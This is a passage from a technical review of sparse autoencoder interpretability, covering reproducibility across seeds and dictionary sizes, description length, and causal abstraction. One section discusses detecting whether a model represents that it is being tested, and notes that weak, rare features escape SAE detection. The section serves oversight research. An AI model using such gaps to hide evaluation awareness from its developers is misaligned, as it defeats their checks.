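A larger dictionary can show what the errors left out of a particular explanation. If influence moves from an error node to more detailed versions of latents already in the explanation, the explanation was incomplete but pointed to the right causes. If it moves to latents for something else, as with the number in the "Celsius" example, the explanation missed a cause. If it stays in the error node, the larger dictionary has not tested that part of the explanation.

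## Whether features and circuits carry over from one dictionary to another

Every larger dictionary comes from a new training run, which starts from different random numbers set by the random seed. A latent can therefore disappear because of the new seed rather than the new size. To tell the two apart, researchers also need to compare dictionaries that differ only in the seed.

### Agreement between training runs

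Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the latents learned by separately trained SAEs, using three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE. In one case, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. They concluded that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

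The low figure may be partly due to the size of these dictionaries. In Peng and colleagues' embedding experiments, a second training run also reproduced far fewer latents when the dictionaries were larger. An explanation written with a large dictionary can therefore fail in a still larger one simply because the larger one came from a different training run.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can avoid much of this disagreement and should report it as routinely as reconstruction error. Their measure takes two dictionaries with $m$ latents each and works in three steps. It first computes the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, ignoring minus signs. It then pairs the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Finally, it averages the similarities of the pairs:

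$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\,d_i \cdot d'_{\sigma(i)}\,\big| .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a pairing of the latents, and all directions have length 1. The score is 1 if the two dictionaries contain the same directions in any order.

The second step prevents one latent from being matched to many others. If latent A has a cosine of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, and latent B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y, A and B are both closest to X. The best one-to-one pairing matches A with Y and B with X, for an average cosine of 0.8.

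Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens of text. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the highest agreement between seeds, with TopK scoring about 0.80. Chance would give only about 0.15, the cosine between a direction and its best match among 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space. But Song and colleagues reported each type of SAE at the settings that gave the highest agreement, so a researcher who chose settings for some other reason would probably get less than 0.80.

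Very different sets of cosines can also average 0.80. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.80, or three quarters of the pairs could match perfectly while the rest had a cosine of 0.2. The TopK dictionaries were closer to the second case, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58 but 8% below 0.34.

Rare latents matched less closely on average than common ones, as they also did across sizes in the embedding experiments. The average similarity was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times per million. But the rarest group contained only 127 latents, and about 1,300 pairs had a cosine below 0.34, so most of the poor matches involved latents more common than those in the rarest group.

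Latents with similar directions usually received similar labels. A language model rated the similarity of the two labels in each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. For most latents, similar directions are therefore reasonable evidence that the meanings match.

The two studies disagree about which SAEs are more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different models and measured agreement differently, and Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, with about 131,000 latents, were eight times as large as Song and colleagues'. Neither ranking is safe to apply to another model without repeating the comparison.

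### Agreement when the true features are known

On artificial data, researchers can check whether dictionaries that agree with each other are also correct. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors in eight dimensions from 16 random directions, with three directions active in each vector. TopK SAEs with exactly 16 latents scored 0.97 against the true directions, while standard SAEs of the same size scored 0.63. The lower score may be close to chance, because in eight dimensions the nearest of 16 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.68 with it.

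The next experiments used dictionaries of the wrong size. When the data had 80 true directions and the SAE had 160 latents, the match with the true directions was still 0.95, but two SAEs trained from different seeds scored only 0.77 against each other. When the data had 800 true directions and the SAE had 80 latents, the match with the true directions was 0.75 and the match between seeds was 0.60.

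The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 affects how to interpret disagreement between dictionaries. An SAE with spare latents can represent one true direction with several similar ones, and these may differ between training runs. The two scores also count different latents. The comparison with the truth pairs each of the 80 true directions with one latent and leaves out the other 80 latents, while the comparison between seeds includes all 160. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree on many latents even though both contain every true feature.

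If a model had a fixed set of equally common features, researchers could in principle find how many there were by looking for the dictionary size at which agreement is highest. But features in text differ greatly in frequency, and Song and colleagues found that SAEs learn disproportionately many latents for common groups of features. On their artificial data, the number of latents for a group grew as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common received about 25 times as many latents. The same dictionary can be too large for common features and too small for rare ones, so no single size is right for both.

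Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that says when two sparse dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their entries. Both must reconstruct the data exactly, and the data must include a suitable set of

$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

vectors, where $k$ is the number of active latents. For 16 latents with three active, this is 940,800 vectors, 19 times as many as in their experiment. For 16,384 latents with just two active, it is about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$. The score of 0.97 shows that much less data can be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for SAEs on language models, which also leave a reconstruction error.

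One-to-one matching is a poor way to test whether a larger dictionary has split a latent into finer ones. Suppose three perpendicular latents of equal strength replace one latent that pointed along their sum. Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the old latent, and only one can be matched to it. The other two remain available to match other latents, although all three are needed to reproduce the old latent's contribution exactly. A low score between dictionaries of different sizes can therefore mean either that an explanation has become more detailed or that it has failed.

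### Similar directions with different activity

Two latents can have exactly the same direction and still be active on different inputs. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square". Two SAEs could both have all four latents and reconstruct that vector equally well, but activate different pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, for some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

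The paper tries to make SAEs more reproducible with three changes to a TopK SAE:

- The SAE keeps the $k$ activities furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- An extra term in the loss pushes latents that are likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions.
- The encoder works in five steps, each of which corrects the activities from the step before.

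The paper pairs latents by direction, as Song and colleagues did, then compares which of them are active on each input. It measures overlap as the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. The results below are for SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| | Squared error | Agreement of directions | Overlap of active latents |
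|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| More perpendicular directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The first row confirms the agreement of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported, on another layer and with a smaller dictionary. But an overlap of 0.40 means that the two SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Many of the latents they didn't share may have been only weakly active, and the overlap counts these as much as strongly active ones. Even so, an explanation's claim about when a latent is active is considerably less reproducible than the latent's direction.

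Allowing negative activities raised the number in common to about 31 of 40, but it also raised the error by 7%. It makes explanations longer too, because a latent that can be negative needs a description for each sign. The other two changes did not help on this model, and the five-step encoder had both the lowest error and the lowest stability. On artificial data with random directions, though, all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to almost 1. The paper's tentative explanation is that training failed to find a good solution on the real activations, although the encoder was capable of one.

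All four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a standard test of whether their latents can detect known concepts. A researcher who chose an SAE by this score or by reconstruction error would not notice the difference in reproducibility.

### Models that have learned nothing

Latents could also agree between dictionaries because of regularities in the text, whether or not the model has learned to use them. One way to check is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for Pythia models of many sizes, randomising the weights in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs on trained models did, and their latents had similar scores for how well automatic descriptions fitted them.

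A random network can still have interpretable latents because its activations depend on its input. If the network assigns the word "degrees" a particular random vector, an SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and the label "the word 'degrees'" will be accurate. The latent then reflects the input text rather than anything the model learned to do with it.

A good label for latent 212 and a match in a larger dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses metric recipes to predict "Celsius". The latent's effect on the output is more informative. Removing a latent from a random network also changes its output, but there is no reason to expect the change to favour sensible words.

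Heap and colleagues recommend randomised models as a routine baseline, together with measures of how abstract a latent is. The same baseline would be useful for studying persistence across dictionary sizes. If latents from a randomised model persisted in a larger dictionary as often as those from a trained one, their persistence would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether SAEs do better than random baselines. A dictionary of random directions, for example, would show how much of a score comes from having many directions to choose from.

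### Dictionaries trained to preserve the output

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations, including variation that may not affect the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs to preserve the output. During training, they replaced the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and penalised any change in its output probabilities. They kept the sparsity penalty but did not penalise inaccurate reconstruction.

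Such an SAE might preserve the output by routing information through a path the model does not normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third type that also had to reproduce the activations in later layers. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts. Each started with 46,080 latents, and a latent counted as in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

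| What training preserves | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third SAE needed about half as many active latents as the ordinary one, and 11,000 fewer in total. Many latents in an ordinary dictionary therefore seem to describe distinctions that have little effect on the model's predictions. But the total number of latents in use is not a count of the model's features, because Braun and colleagues could reduce it in any of the three types of SAE by raising the learning rate, with little loss of quality up to a point.

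They also looked for signs of splitting by measuring each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained only on the output, and 0.04 higher than in the third type. This suggests that some splits separate cases the model treats alike. But when they varied the sparsity penalty, the average similarity rose as the number of latents in use fell, the opposite of what one would expect if more latents meant more splitting. The measure may respond to sparsity or accuracy as well as to splitting.

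Ordinary SAEs and SAEs of the third type learned similar latents from different seeds, but SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different latents from each seed. The reconstructions from these output-trained SAEs also led to later-layer activations that were much further from the originals. Many different sets of latents can therefore produce nearly the same output, so the fact that a whole dictionary preserves a model's behaviour is weak evidence for any particular latent in it. The effects of individual latents or groups of latents need separate tests.

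Braun and colleagues varied dictionary size in one comparison. Enlarging the ordinary SAE from 46,080 to 76,800 latents did not noticeably improve the trade-off between prediction loss and the number of active latents. Larger dictionaries may mostly have added detail that is not needed for the output. But the ordinary SAE in the table used only 26,000 of its 46,080 latents, so the extra latents may have remained unused.

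### Whether splitting dilutes a latent's role

If several latents split the role of an older one, each may look unimportant when tested alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, offer this as one explanation for a large difference between SAEs on two families of models. They studied attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares a token's "query" with the "keys" of other tokens, and the tokens whose keys score higher get a larger share of the attention.

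Liu and Deng estimated a latent's role from the model's weights, without running the model on text. They treated the latent's decoder direction as a whole activation vector, computed the query it would produce in the next layer, and compared that query with the keys of all latents in the dictionary. A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys together received more than 95% of its attention.

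On average across layers, 53.82% of the latents for Gemma-2-9B were query specialists, compared with 9.75% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 latents and the Llama dictionaries had 32,768, but the models and SAE training also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dictionary size. Gemma-2-2B had dictionaries of the same size as Gemma-2-9B, and its figure was 39.54%, so the model alone can make a considerable difference.

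Liu and Deng's argument for dilution starts with a vector $x$ that one latent represents in a small dictionary. In a larger one, two latents might represent it as

$$x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x ,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A query made from $\alpha x$ has only $\alpha$ times the original score with every key, so neither latent may pass a threshold that the old one passed.

This version of the argument leaves out a step in their measurement. Before computing the query, they normalise each decoder direction the way the model normalises its activations, which removes differences in length. Both $\alpha x$ and $x$ therefore give the same query, so there is no dilution.

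Dilution can still occur if the new latents have different directions. If two perpendicular latents of equal length add up to $x$, each has a cosine of 0.71 with it. If a latent's query gives one key 95% of the attention and the other 16,383 keys have equal scores, shrinking that key's lead in score to 0.71 of its original size would reduce its share of the attention to 32%.

Having more competing keys makes less difference. In the same example, doubling the number of keys lowers the share from 95% to about 90%. When Liu and Deng lowered the threshold for Llama to 90%, the proportion of specialists rose only from 9.75% to 11.71%. Even at a 25% threshold it was 28.83%, below both Gemma figures at the 95% threshold. The number of keys therefore explains little of the gap. Liu and Deng also suggest that Llama's latents may act more often on layers beyond the next one, which their method does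 not examine.

A lower score from the weights may not mean a smaller effect when the model runs, because the method ignores how strongly a latent activates. Suppose a "metric recipe" latent splits into one for metric baking recipes and one for metric meat recipes. If "metric" and "baking" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the baking latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with "metric" but an activation of 1.41, so removing it removes the whole "metric" component. The baking latent affects fewer texts than its parent did, but on those texts its effect through "metric" is just as large.

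Several latents may instead be active on the same text, each supplying part of "metric". Removing any one then leaves the others in place, so all of them may seem unimportant. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by removing the latents separately and then together on the same texts. In the first case, removing one latent has nearly the full effect on each text, while the second requires removing the whole group.

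Within a single dictionary, the weights help predict effects. Liu and Deng removed query specialists one at a time on real prompts and measured the change in attention at the head where each was supposed to matter. As a control, they removed non-specialist latents that were active at the same place and had decoder directions of similar length. In 18 sets of comparisons across two models, the specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs, typically by a factor of about 100. They did not repeat the test on matching latents in a larger dictionary, so dilution remains a hypothesis.

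### Circuits across dictionaries

A circuit is an explanation of how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. When those parts are latents, the circuit also includes claims about how the latents affect one another. Song and colleagues argue that such claims are suspect if the latents change between training runs. They also cite findings that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour in a single model.

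A circuit may carry over between dictionaries even when its individual latents do not. Two dictionaries might divide "Texas" into different latents, but in both, the Texas latents as a group could lead to the latents for its capital. Comparing individual latents would then show little agreement, while comparing groups would show the same circuit. Matching decoder directions cannot establish whether this happens in practice.

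No experiment described here rebuilds the same circuit with dictionaries of several sizes while holding the model, prompts and training method fixed. The closest evidence is about single steps in a circuit. Chanin and colleagues found that switching first-letter latents changed the model's answer more reliably in a dictionary of 16,000 latents than in one of 65,000. Anthropic's researchers found that latents for producing a particular word became less general as their dictionaries grew. Both results suggest circuits made of single latents will often change with dictionary size, but neither study tested whether circuits made of groups of latents would stay the same.

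To isolate the effect of size, researchers would train dictionaries of each size with several seeds, on the same activations. It would be safest to do this both with the number of active latents fixed and with that number tuned separately for each size. They would then build the circuit for the same prompts in every dictionary and compare which inputs activate corresponding groups and how removing each group affects the output and later groups. Graphs with smaller error nodes might contain additional paths, so researchers should also check whether the old paths still have the same influence.

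In the "Celsius" example, suppose that removing latent 212 lowers the log-probability of "Celsius" by 2.0, and that removing its counterparts in other dictionaries of the same size lowers it by 1.7 to 2.2. If removing the corresponding group of latents in every larger dictionary lowers it by about 1.9, the effect has survived the change of size, even if no single latent matches latent 212. If the reduction is about 0.5 in every larger dictionary, the change of size has probably weakened the effect. If it is 1.9 for some seeds and 0.5 for others, the explanation depends on the training run, and comparing only one dictionary of each size could have led to either conclusion.

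## Whether an explanation has to survive a change of dictionary

If removing latent 212 affects "Celsius" much more than removing its counterparts in a larger dictionary does, researchers may disagree about whether the first explanation has failed, because they require different things of an explanation. Some require only that it work for the task at hand. Others think a result that changes with an arbitrary setting, such as dictionary size, is about that setting. An intermediate position allows explanations at several levels of detail, as long as the coarser ones follow from the finer ones.

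### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues stitched dictionaries together and broke latents down with meta-SAEs, and concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task, such as steering a model or making it unlearn something. They acknowledge having no method for predicting which size that will be.

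Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar turn in March 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues published an update whose title announced negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and a lower priority for SAE research (cited in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, 2025). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that in 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by proxy tasks, which researchers can measure now and on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. On this view, scores for reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability are weak evidence of progress.

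The pragmatists' best argument is that other sciences explain the same system at several levels without treating one as the only correct level. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a computer, which one can describe by the bits in its memory or by the assembly code it runs. More detail can even make an explanation worse. The paper discusses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, giving crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, if a model writes "Celsius" after any metric recipe, an explanation that cites a latent for metric baking recipes wrongly suggests that baking matters.

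The computer example works because each assembly instruction corresponds to definite operations on bits, so the two descriptions cannot contradict each other. Training two dictionaries separately on the same activations does not guarantee such a correspondence, so their descriptions could conflict.

Choosing a dictionary size by its results also makes a false explanation more likely to pass a test. If a false explanation has a 5% chance of passing at any one size, and a researcher tries eight sizes, it has a 34% chance of passing at least once, assuming the tests are independent. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the size on one set of prompts and testing the explanation on another.

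### Description length as a rule for choosing

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a less subjective way to choose. Imagine sending activation vectors to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent, the message has to give its number in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits for a dictionary of $m$ latents, and its strength, which takes another $B$ bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

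$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 m) .$$

The researcher sets a limit on the error, trains several SAEs that stay within it, and keeps the one with the shortest description. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. The decoder also takes bits to send, but only once, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave those bits out when there is a lot of data.

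For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active latents per token and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance. Doubling this dictionary would add one bit per active latent, so it would reduce the total only if the number of active latents fell from 65 to about 62 with no increase in error.

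At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006, because identifying the latent takes 1,999 bits and its strength takes 7. The published figure is the product of these two numbers instead of their sum. The ordinary SAE still has the shorter description, but the penalty for an enormous dictionary is much smaller than published.

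They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same error on new images. Large dictionaries with few active latents learned what looked like whole digits from the training set, while small ones with many active latents learned tiny fragments. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

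Description length can also reverse the preference for composed latents. If a latent is active with probability $p$, reporting whether it is active takes on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. Take two properties that each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, separate latents for them take 0.938 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the combination, and leaving the other two for inputs with only one property, raises this to 0.954. If the two properties occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent lowers it to 0.685. A rule that only counts active latents would add the third latent in both cases.

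The same reasoning favours keeping a general latent alongside its special cases. If birds are 5% of inputs and all animals are 10%, using separate latents for birds and for other animals takes 0.573 bits. Reporting whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.569 bits. The second scheme never takes more bits than the first, but here it saves less than 1%, so other considerations could easily outweigh the saving.

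Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that description length makes the choice of dictionary size principled, but the choice still depends on how much error the researcher allows. For the eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, with 7 bits per strength, description length rises with every increase in dictionary size, from 584 bits to 1,035. Choosing the shortest description therefore means choosing the smallest dictionary that meets the error limit. That dictionary has 3,072 latents if the limit on mean squared error is 2.0, and 12,288 if it is 1.5. A researcher could base the limit on how much the model's predictions may worsen, but would still have to decide how much worsening to accept.

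A short description of the activations can also misidentify what causes the model's output. Suppose nearly all the metric recipes in the training text are for baking. A "metric baking" latent may then give the shortest description, even if the model writes "Celsius" because of the metric units alone. Description length is a reasonable way to pick a dictionary, but explanations that use that dictionary need the same causal tests as any others.

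### Robustness

The case for a stricter standard is that an explanation that changes with dictionary size partly reflects that size, just as survey answers that change with the order of the questions partly reflect the order. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and he used robustness to distinguish real things from products of a single method. By this standard, an explanation found with only one dictionary does not yet deserve much trust.

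Song and colleagues give practical reasons for requiring agreement between training runs. If latents change from run to run, researchers have to relabel them each time. The case is stronger when a developer trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the latents and their labels. Outsiders cannot check the labels against the data, so agreement between runs is one of the few signs of reliability the developer can offer.

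Wimsatt also warned that results can seem robust because the methods share an assumption. Two SAEs of different sizes usually have the same training objective. Dorrell showed that an L1 penalty of any strength makes strict hierarchies unstable, so two SAEs trained with this penalty could both lack a general "dog" feature even if the model has one. Agreement between an SAE and a linear probe is better evidence, because a probe is trained on labels and needs no sparsity penalty.

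A disagreement between dictionaries doesn't always count against an explanation. For example, the GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents has no latent for "make sure", but that is no reason to doubt an explanation that uses one from a larger dictionary. It is fair to require an explanation to hold across different settings only when a researcher has no good reason to prefer one setting to another. A larger dictionary with lower reconstruction error and a similar number of active latents is a serious test, but a dictionary is a weak test if it reconstructs the relevant text much worse.

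### Uniqueness

A stricter standard would require an explanation to be the only one that passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is realistic on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first found 85 circuits, here meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves. For each circuit, they then listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. This produced an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

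As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

These are toy networks, and most of the results may not carry over to language models. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the question in pre-trained language models from three families. It tests every subset of a small group of neurons to see how much of the group is necessary and whether separate parts of it are each enough on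 their own. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found circuits for the same task that differed in structure but were all sparse and faithful to the model.

None of the XOR explanations involved a dictionary, so fixing the dictionary size would not make explanations unique. Rejecting an SAE explanation only because another one exists would be unreasonable. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, yet describe different computations. An explanation with one "metric recipe" latent and another with separate latents for baking and meat differ in how much they simplify, so both can be true. But they conflict if, according to the second, the model uses the number 180 and ignores the units.

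When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers need other grounds for preferring one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such grounds, called explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science. These include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to explain several behaviours with the same parts, and "fruitfulness", one form of which is success on a practical task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore count the practical success that the pragmatists care about as evidence for an explanation, but not as a sufficient test.

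The virtue that bears most directly on dictionary size comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score for an explanation $E$,

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E) ,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if $E$ is true and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. They suspect that many SAE explanations fail this test, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents whenever an explanation runs into trouble. Latents that hardly affect the output are also free parameters, since one can change their part in the explanation without making its predictions worse.

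### Claims that something is absent

The pragmatic view is weakest when researchers want to show that a model lacks something. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has helped detect harmful requests, but none of its latents seems to concern testing. That success is no evidence that the dictionary would have a latent for testing if the model did represent being tested. The feature could be missing from a dictionary of this size or be in the reconstruction error.

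*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes the general objection that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that also predict success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. In the example, we would expect success on the proxy whether the dictionary covers everything important or only common kinds of harmful request.

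A pragmatist can reply that the developer chose the wrong proxy, and that a better one would be the method's detection rate on models trained to represent that they are being tested. Suppose the developer trains 40 such models, and the method detects the representation in 38 of them and never reports it in models that lack it. If the developer originally put the chance that a new model has the representation at 50%, a negative result lowers it to about 5%. The developer can draw this conclusion without knowing whether the dictionary is complete or its latents are atomic.

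This is a good reply, but the 5% holds only if the new model represents testing much as the 40 did. Deliberate training may produce a strong, frequent feature, while one that arises by itself may be weak and rare, and SAEs most often leave out features of that kind. The developer would need to vary the strength and frequency of the planted feature and report where detection begins to fail.

A claim of absence also assumes that anything the model represents would show up as a feature. Smith questioned this assumption in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Researchers have good evidence that models represent some properties as directions, but Smith argued that this evidence doesn't establish the strong hypothesis, which is that a model's computation consists of such features. If he is right, even a perfect dictionary would not be a complete inventory of what the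 model represents, and we shouldn't expect every good explanation to match entries in one final list. Leask and colleagues credit the same essay for their example of the coloured shapes.

### Recovering the coarse explanation from the finer one

An explanation can leave out details and still be correct, as long as those details don't contradict it. Geiger and colleagues make this precise with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Here, the simple model could be the explanation written with a small dictionary, and the detailed model could be the latents of a large dictionary and their effects.

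Getting from the detailed model to the simple one takes at most three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable that need no separate treatment. For "Celsius", a researcher might drop the "flour" latent, merge the latents for metric baking and metric meat recipes, and record only whether the merged group is active. The result is a faithful summary if

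$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the simple model. $L_i$ is the state of the detailed model after the intervention, and $\tau$ translates this state into the simple model's terms. $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the simple model after the corresponding intervention. In words, intervening on the detailed model and then summarising has to give the same result as making the intervention in the summary.

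Merging too much breaks this condition. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ equals $X + 2$. If the simple model merges the two values of $X$, it cannot predict whether $Y$ will be 2 or 3. A coarse latent has the same fault if it covers finer latents with different effects on the output.

Exact abstractions can be chained. If an explanation with 4,000 latents faithfully summarises one with 64,000, and that one faithfully summarises the network, then the first also summarises the network. In practice the fit is only approximate, and errors of 0.3 at each of two steps can add up to 0.6. The reconstruction error also affects the output, so the detailed model needs a variable for it. If a researcher drops this variable without checking its effect, the rest may not be a faithful summary.

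Recombination is harder to handle. In a dictionary with a latent for each coloured shape, the "blue square" latent would have to belong to both the "blue" group and the "square" group, but the older theory did not allow groups to overlap. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by changing coordinates before grouping. With separate coordinates for blue and square, a researcher can remove the blue part of the "blue square" latent without changing the shape. An explanation based on "blue" can then survive in the larger dictionary, even though no group of whole latents has the right effect.

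Researchers can test an abstraction with interchange interventions, which set part of the model to the value it would have on another input. For example, they could run the model on a recipe in cups but give the "metric recipe" group the activity it has on a metric recipe. If the explanation is correct, "Celsius" should become more likely. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the simple model correctly predicts the output. Because the group's activity comes from a real input, its value occurs in normal operation, though its combination with the other text may still be unusual.

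More than one explanation can get a perfect score under causal abstraction. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to map them onto the neurons, including some for each algorithm. So causal abstraction can show that an explanation is consistent with the finer one, but other explanations may be consistent with it too. It is still the most useful of the standards for dictionary size, since it allows feature splitting and rules out explanations that the finer latents contradict.

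### An invented test on 1,000 tokens

The following numbers are invented. A latent in a small dictionary is active on 1,000 tokens, and removing it lowers the log-probability of the expected next token by 1.5 on average. In a larger dictionary, three latents are active on 450, 350 and 150 of these tokens, with no overlap, and none is active on the remaining 50. The table shows two possible results of removing each new latent on its share of these tokens.

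| New latent | Tokens | Drop in log-probability, case 1 | Drop in log-probability, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second | 350 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Third | 150 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Average over 950 tokens | | 1.5 | 1.53 |

In case 1, the larger dictionary refines the explanation. The three latents may differ in meaning, but they have the same effect and together cover 95% of the original tokens. The old explanation was correct for those tokens but less detailed.

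In case 2, the average effect is almost the same, but the explanation is false for 150 tokens. Removing the third latent makes the expected token more likely on these, so the latent was lowering its probability. The old explanation still holds approximately for the other 800 covered tokens, and a researcher could keep it in a narrower form, but the claim that the old latent stood for one thing with one effect is false.

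Whether one notices the mismatch depends on how one summarises it. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by measuring a distance for each intervention and then combining the distances, for example by averaging them. Other researchers use the maximum. In case 2, the predicted drop of 1.5 differs from the actual drop by 0.5 on 800 tokens and by 2.5 on 150. The average distance is 0.82 and the maximum is 2.5, so both reveal a problem that comparing the average effects would hide. The maximum is very strict because one odd token in a thousand can determine it. Reporting the share of tokens within a stated distance may be more informative. For a distance of 0.5, that share is 84% in case 2 and 100% in case 1.

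The hard-to-vary score leads to the same conclusions. Suppose the measured effects scatter around their true values with a standard deviation of 1 and the tokens are independent. In case 2, replacing the single effect with three separate ones improves the log-probability of the data by about 820 bits. The penalty for an extra 30-word sentence is roughly 300 bits, at 10 bits per word, so the longer explanation scores higher. In case 1, the extra sentence doesn't improve the log-probability, so the short explanation scores higher.

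The 50 uncovered tokens need separate attention. A more specific latent may have absorbed them, as the "short" latent did for words that start with S. The information may also have moved into the reconstruction error, or the old latent may have been active on these tokens by mistake. If all 50 come from recipes in French, the explanation has a gap that its author can describe. If they have nothing in common and the old latent was only weakly active on them, they matter less.

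### What authors could report

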